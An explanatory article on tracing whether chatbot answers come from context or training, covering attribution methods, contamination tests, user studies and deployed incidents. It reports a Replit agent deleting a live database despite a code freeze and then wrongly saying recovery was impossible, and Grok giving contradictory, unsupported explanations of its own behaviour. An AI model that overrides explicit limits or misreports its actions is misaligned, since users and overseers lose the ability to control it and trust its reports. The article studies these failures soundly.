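influence(z, answer) = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how a small change in each weight would affect L. The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The formula estimates how L for the answer would change if the training document z counted slightly more, and a negative result means that z made the answer more likely. In principle, the formula can detect this influence even when z shares no words with the answer.

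Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a model with billions of weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says approximations made it possible to trace the behaviour of large language models, beginning with work by Grosse and colleagues in 2023. But it also cites recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) goes beyond the estimates by changing the training data and checking the effect on particular components of a model, though this is harder to do for every answer a chatbot gives.

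The choice of method also affects which training documents seem important to an answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. They agreed moderately when they used the same kind of information, but little when they used different kinds.

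Influence scores can also shrink when the context supplies the answer. For a single token with probability p, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p. In the earlier invented example, the sentence about France raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.99, so 1 − p fell from 0.10 to 0.01. Other things being equal, the influence score of every training document about France would be about a tenth as large, even though the model had learned just as much from it.

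### Testing whether a collection was in training

When the training data is private, researchers may not know whether a model has seen a document. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related test, CoDeC, designed to detect whether a model has trained on the questions used to evaluate it. The test requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text, but not to its weights or training data.

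The test measures how well the model predicts each item in a collection, first alone and then after another item from the same collection:

Δ(x) = log p(x | another item) − log p(x)

With an unfamiliar collection, the added item usually helps because it shows the model the topic, style and format. A model trained on the collection has already learned these, and the researchers think the extra item disrupts what it has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that become less likely when another item is added (negative Δ).

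Zawalski and colleagues tested models with published training data, and the scores separated training collections from new ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9 per cent. The three older methods they compared reached 76 to 90 per cent. When they fine-tuned models on particular collections, the scores rose above 90 per cent each time. This is good evidence that training raises the scores, because the collection stayed the same and only the model changed.

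A high score doesn't prove that the exact texts were in the training data. Training on part of a question set or on altered copies also raised the score, and training on similar material raised it by a smaller amount. Most new collections scored below 20 per cent, but very varied ones could reach 60 per cent. The researchers treat scores above 80 per cent as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same collection.

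A company can use CoDeC to estimate whether its chatbot trained on material like the documents it retrieves. If it did, the chatbot may be able to answer from its weights even when it cites those documents. CoDeC needs about 100 items for a stable estimate, so it can't identify the source of a single answer.

### When both sources could supply the answer

The methods give quite different results when the answer is in both the context and the weights. The table shows the result each would probably give if a model read "The capital of France is Paris" and answered "Paris".

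| Method | Needs | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki probe | Weights | The answer came from the context |
| Computational reality monitoring | Weights | The sentence resembles training data |
| Leave-one-out or ContextCite | Word probabilities | The sentence gets a score near zero |
| Text matching | Training data | Many documents contain the sentence |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Many documents have small influences |
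| CoDeC | Word probabilities and similar texts | The model probably trained on such texts |

The first and third results could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, since a model may take an answer from a passage even when it could have recalled it from training. Brink and colleagues ran their probe on questions that a model could answer from either source, and it classified 87.1 per cent of the answers as contextual. Leave-one-out would give a low score to many of the passages supplied with those questions, because the model didn't need them.

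The 87.1 per cent figure is hard to verify because the probe's training data had no cases with both sources, and "both" was not among its possible labels. A "context" label might therefore mean that the model used the passage, or only that the passage contained the answer. The same ambiguity affects the experiments on the source trace.

A finer measurement would estimate how much each source contributed to each word. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) analyses, token by token, how the two kinds of knowledge jointly shape a model's explanations. But researchers would still need a way to check such estimates, and when the sources overlap, they have no independent record of what the model used.

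A combination of simpler checks can still detect the overlap. Suppose a passage states the answer but has an attribution score near zero, and the model gives the same answer without any context. Then the passage and the weights can each support the answer. This separates the article about gold from the irrelevant minutes, but it doesn't show whether the model read "Au" in the article or recalled it.

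## Deployed chatbots: recorded cases and what users believe

Most users of commercial chatbots cannot use the methods for measuring an answer's source. When a chatbot does something odd in public and users ask it why, they can only compare its explanation with whatever other record exists, such as a company statement, the product's documentation, or the result of trying something the chatbot said was impossible. Some of these records are good enough to refute an explanation. In other cases, the record shows only that the chatbot gave several explanations and that nobody outside the company knows which of them, if any, was right.

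### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then wrote at length about the supposed persecution of white South Africans. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject.

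When users asked Grok for the reason, it told one that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to bring up the topic. According to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025), CNBC got similar replies through several accounts, in one case by asking whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss "white genocide" specifically. Grok's replies suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data" and gave Musk's influence as the likely origin. But the next morning Grok told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies".

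Late that day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the "Grok response bot's prompt on X", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If xAI's account is correct, the cause was an instruction in the context, so Grok was right that it had received one, and its alternative suggestion about training data was wrong. xAI blamed an employee, and its account does not support Grok's guess about Musk.

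The denial the next morning is harder to classify. Newsday reports that fixes arrived on Wednesday, so by Thursday the prompt may no longer have contained the instruction. A model that can see only its current prompt could correctly find no such instruction and still mislead a user asking about the day before.

The company's statement is the only direct record of the cause, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming one employee. But the outside evidence fits the statement fairly well. The replies started suddenly, appeared under questions of every kind and kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck took this as a sign that someone had fixed the response in advance. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output. The replies alone couldn't prove this, though, because a chatbot can be made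 obsessed with a topic in other ways. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately made obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by a more controlled method.

Even where Grok was right, it may not have been reporting what it found in its prompt. Its replies to CNBC cited news stories and X posts about its strange behaviour, and many X users already suspected that its instructions had been changed. They had good reason to, since in February xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. Grok could therefore have been right by repeating the users' suspicion. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of the changed prompt. Platformer warned against trusting this text, and it can't be checked against xAI's statement, which doesn't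 include the prompt's wording as 404 Media quotes it.

### A prompt history with a gap

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In principle, users could then check what Grok told them about its instructions. An incident two months later showed a weakness in that record.

In July 2025, Grok inserted antisemitic comments into its answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the language responsible, which means it removed parts of the instructions and checked what changed. The company named three lines, including one that told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Users can't run this kind of removal test on the system prompt. It is better evidence than the May statement because it connects particular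 words to the behaviour, but the quoted passage contains no figures, so readers have to take xAI's word for the size of the effect.

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the line about political correctness is missing from the history of Grok's published prompts. Someone who checked Grok's behaviour against that history would have concluded that the instruction never existed. Willison blames a manual process for publishing the prompts and suggests updating the repository automatically.

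The same post describes a smaller case that shows how little a chatbot's agreement can mean. An anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, for its system prompt and saw a message that Grok was unable to show it. The user then asked a leading question, whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison first reported this as evidence of a new restriction, but later added that the cause might be a display fault, since the prompt seems to contain formatting tags that the website fails to show correctly. Text that looked like pieces of the prompt might also have come from a web search that found ordinary Grok 4's prompt. Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok's "Yes" was true.

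### Why X suspended Grok

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account, and the chatbot gave several explanations when it returned. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It also mentioned technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had flagged. It told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and made it more blunt, and it accused Musk and xAI of censoring it. NDTV (2025) reproduces two of Grok's posts from the day of the suspension. In one, Grok described the official details as unclear, but in the other it gave hateful-conduct rules as the cause without hedging. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers.

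Some of these answers are compatible, since X could have suspended the account under its hateful-conduct policy because of the posts about Gaza. A technical bug would be a different cause. There is too little outside evidence to tell which explanation is correct. AFP found no official explanation, Gizmodo reported only that X had referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts", and Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error". He added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

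Musk was very probably right on this point, though he had his own reasons to dismiss Grok's answers. People or software at X decide to suspend an account. That decision leaves nothing in the model's weights, and it enters the context only if someone writes about it in a post, a news story or the prompt. Grok could search the posts and news stories, though perhaps not the prompt, so at best it could repeat the very little that other people had found out. Its answer about the July update may be an example. xAI had publicly blamed its instructions to Grok for the chatbot's behaviour that month, and Grok seems to have used the same cause to explain the suspension.

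Benj Edwards uses Grok's suspension as an example in *Why It's a Mistake to Ask Chatbots About Their Mistakes*, an Ars Technica article from the same month. He argues that a question like "Why were you suspended?" assumes the chatbot is a single person who lived through the event, but a chatbot product is often several programs working together. A separate program may filter or block messages, and the language model that writes the answers has no access to the reasons.

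### Replit and the impossible rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing an AI agent from Replit that writes and runs code for the user. According to The Stack (2025), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a live database with records for some 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

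Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), he writes that the agent told him Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't cover databases. It also said it had destroyed every version of this database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data.

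This is the best-documented case here, at least on the question of the rollback. The agent had made a definite claim about what the product could do, and one successful rollback was enough to refute it. The product's documentation also contradicted the claim. According to a passage from Replit's quick-start guide quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards later edits "as well as any database changes".

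According to LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, which probably explains the mistake. Without them in its context, the model would have had to answer from its training. Many ordinary databases can't undo a deletion unless someone has made a backup, so "impossible" was a reasonable guess about databases in general, but Lemkin needed to know whether this one could be restored.

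Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent agreed, listed what it had done wrong and rated the disaster 95 out of 100. At one point it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". Masad confirmed the deletion, and the commands and the broken instruction were probably still in the agent's context, so it could have used them to report what it did. Nothing in the record supports its claim that it panicked. That claim may have come from training, since the model learned from text by people, and a person who deletes a database may well describe panicking. Lemkin also didn't publish all his prompts or the full sequence of events, so nobody can check how far his questions steered the agent towards a confession.

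Anyone investigating a similar incident should perhaps question the agent before restoring the data. Replit's documentation now lists the conversation among the things a checkpoint saves and a rollback restores. After a rollback, the agent's context may therefore contain no mention of the deletion, in which case the agent will have to answer any question about it from the question alone.

### Where the goblins came from

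In the cases so far, outsiders tried to check explanations that a chatbot gave. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation by the company itself. OpenAI could see its models' training data, rewards and prompts, and used them to trace a habit to its cause without relying on the models' own explanations.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A researcher noticed a few and asked for a count, which showed that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time. The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the words clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

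ChatGPT's personalities are partly a matter of the system prompt. The Nerdy one told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, but the extract that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses and 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore far more common with this personality than without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

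OpenAI then examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces many outputs and a scoring system rewards some more than others. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and this reward favoured the ones with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. The reward did this unintentionally, because it was encouraging playful writing and goblins counted as playful. An investigator who had not checked the training might have blamed the prompt.

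OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, so in theory the model could have learned to mention goblins only to Nerdy users. The company tracked both words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, goblins might go from 40 to 80 mentions per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.5 to 1 per thousand without it. Both rates double, though the word remains rare without the prompt.

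The company thinks that later training then strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If some of those outputs contain goblins, the next model learns from them and produces more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and the investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

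OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this at once when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to the prompt there. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction from a Wired report: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless the user's query clearly calls for it. Futurism reports that Nik Pash, a member of the Codex team, confirmed on X that the model's frequent mentions of goblins were one of the reasons for the instruction.

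The table shows why neither "training" nor "the prompt" is a sufficient answer to the question of where a goblin came from.

| Setting | In the prompt | Learned in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Nerdy | Be playful | Goblins earn a reward | Goblins very common |
| ChatGPT without Nerdy | Nothing about this style | The same habit, carried over | Goblins rarer, but increasing |
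| GPT-5.5 in Codex, early tests | No rule against creatures | A habit copied from earlier outputs | Goblins frequent enough to notice |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, later | Avoid creatures | The same weights as before | Goblins suppressed, if the rule works |

The first two rows use the same model, so the difference in how often goblins appear depends on the prompt. But the Nerdy prompt didn't ask for goblins. The model produced so many because training had rewarded them when that prompt was present. In the second row, the prompt is absent from the context but is still part of the explanation, because the model learned the habit in training with that prompt. In the last row, a change to the prompt hides the habit, which remains in the weights.

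A model asked why it mentions goblins would have little basis for explaining any of this. If a ChatGPT user isn't using the Nerdy personality, nothing in the context points to it, and the weights hold the effect of the reward but no record of it. The answer "I like to keep things playful" would describe the habit fairly without explaining its cause.

The record is a company's account of its own mistake, with internal data that outsiders can't examine. It is still more convincing than xAI's statement from May 2025, because OpenAI made several comparisons that could have come out differently, such as the count without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't report the decisive experiment of training the same model again without that reward, and writes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training.

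Users can test the last step themselves. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" deleted from its instructions. Giving Codex the same tasks several times with and without those lines would be a removal test on part of a system prompt, which companies seldom make possible.

### What users think happens to their words

Whether a false source report does harm depends partly on what the user already believes about chatbots. The most useful evidence here comes from interviews that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) conducted for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*. They asked 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT what they disclosed to the chatbots and how they thought the systems worked. The researchers also examined real ChatGPT conversations for sensitive information.

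The interviewees had different ideas about how ChatGPT produces an answer. Some saw it as close to magic and couldn't really explain how it got from the question to the reply. Others imagined a very good search engine that looks up material and assembles it. Still others described a system that predicts words from patterns, which is the most accurate of the three views. They also disagreed about whether the company used their messages as training data or only to judge how well the system was doing.

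These beliefs were about privacy, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge source reports. But the beliefs suggest how the same report could mislead people in different ways. Someone who pictures a search engine will probably take "this comes from my training data" to mean that the chatbot looked the fact up, and may expect that it can name the page. Someone who thinks every message becomes training data straight away could take "I learned this in training" to include what they typed last week.

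Memory features make the second misunderstanding easier to fall into. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with 18 users about chatbots that store notes and retrieve them in later conversations. The users had varied and often incomplete ideas of how this works. They liked the convenience but worried about privacy and about whether the chatbot had remembered things correctly. They wanted to review, edit and delete memories. They also wanted to see how the chatbot used memories and what it inferred from them, which amounts to asking for reliable reports of what in its answers came from memory.

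Users can understandably mistake a chatbot's stored notes for learning. If a user mentions an allergy on Monday and the chatbot leaves nuts out of a recipe on Friday, the user can't tell whether it read a saved note or the model itself had learned about the allergy. The belief that chatbots learn from their users can also be partly true, since a company may use the same message to train a later model. Product language adds to the confusion. Replit's documentation includes "Agent memory" among the things a checkpoint saves and describes it as "The AI's understanding of your project architecture". A programmer could reasonably take that to mean that the model had learned the project.

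### Explanations and trust

An explanation may change how much people trust an answer even if it contains no information about where the answer came from. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with how often the model was right and with its internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

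People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The model's own probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The default explanations left out information about reliability that the model's probabilities contained. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, for example by admitting uncertainty, people judged the accuracy of the answers better.

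In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a chatbot's answers. They first watched 16 people use a chatbot and think aloud, then ran a controlled experiment with 308. Explanations made participants rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether these were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This is some reason to want chatbots to show where an answer comes from by citing real sources that people can open, which a statement such as "I know this from my training" does not do.

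First-person wording also seems to matter, although the evidence comes from expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted and followed them less and got more of the questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People evidently took the first-person phrase as a report about the system's state. If so, they may take a confident "I was instructed" or "I panicked" the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

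These experiments show that explanations can raise people's confidence in an answer without helping them judge it. None of them tested whether people believe a chatbot's report of where its answer came from. It is reasonable to guess that a false statement about an answer's source has the same effect as an explanation, but this still needs to be tested.

### Hidden causes and fluent answers

In most of these cases, users had to ask because they couldn't see the cause. Grok brought up South Africa because of an instruction in its prompt on X, where readers saw only the question and the reply. Codex users who saw no mention of goblins couldn't tell that a rule was keeping goblins out of the replies unless they read the tool's instructions. Stored memories can also affect a reply without appearing in the conversation. Someone who assumes that the conversation on the screen is the whole context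 will logically conclude that anything in the reply that didn't come from that conversation came from training.

The chatbot then fills the gap with a fluent sentence about itself. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* demonstrates this. It describes a new conversation in which the user brought up advice about hiring a giraffe that ChatGPT had supposedly given earlier. ChatGPT apologised for the advice, though it had never given any. The model had only the user's message to work from, and it wrote the apology that the message invited. Lemkin's question about the database also invited an apology, and he got one, but in his case there was something to apologise for. A reader can't tell from the tone of the two apologies which one was warranted.

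Journalists sometimes report such statements as findings. Nolan writes that the Replit agent "admitted to" panicking, and Tom's Hardware writes that the agent apparently tried to cover up what it did. "Admitted" suggests that the agent already knew it had panicked and had been hiding it. The record contains only a sentence that the model wrote after Lemkin asked for a reason.

Lemkin told Nolan that he now understood better that such tools "lie" and that he should have challenged what the agent told him. Trying the rollback did help him, but challenging the agent in the same conversation might not have helped much. Its earlier claim was already in the context, and a doubtful question could have pushed it towards a different answer that was no better supported.

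### How often this happens

We can learn very little from this evidence about how often chatbots misreport their sources. Grok's replies made the news because they were bizarre, public and about Musk. Suppose a million people a day ask a chatbot to explain itself. A newspaper would run much the same handful of stories whether 1 per cent of the explanations were false (10,000 a day) or 50 per cent (500,000 a day). Correct explanations rarely get reported, and a false one that sounds plausible may go unnoticed.

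Interviewing 19 people is a good way to find out what kinds of belief users hold, but not how common each belief is. If 5 of the 19 described ChatGPT as a search engine, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent, even if the 19 were a random sample, and study volunteers seldom are. Products also change quickly, so people interviewed before ChatGPT had a memory might describe it differently now.

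OpenAI counted mentions of goblins across real traffic, but the figures it published are increases and shares, not the number of responses per thousand that mentioned them. A comparable count of source reports would require a random sample of conversations in which users asked where an answer came from, along with the full context the model received each time. Someone would then have to rerun the answers with parts of that context removed. Only the companies that run the chatbots have the records to do this for real conversations.
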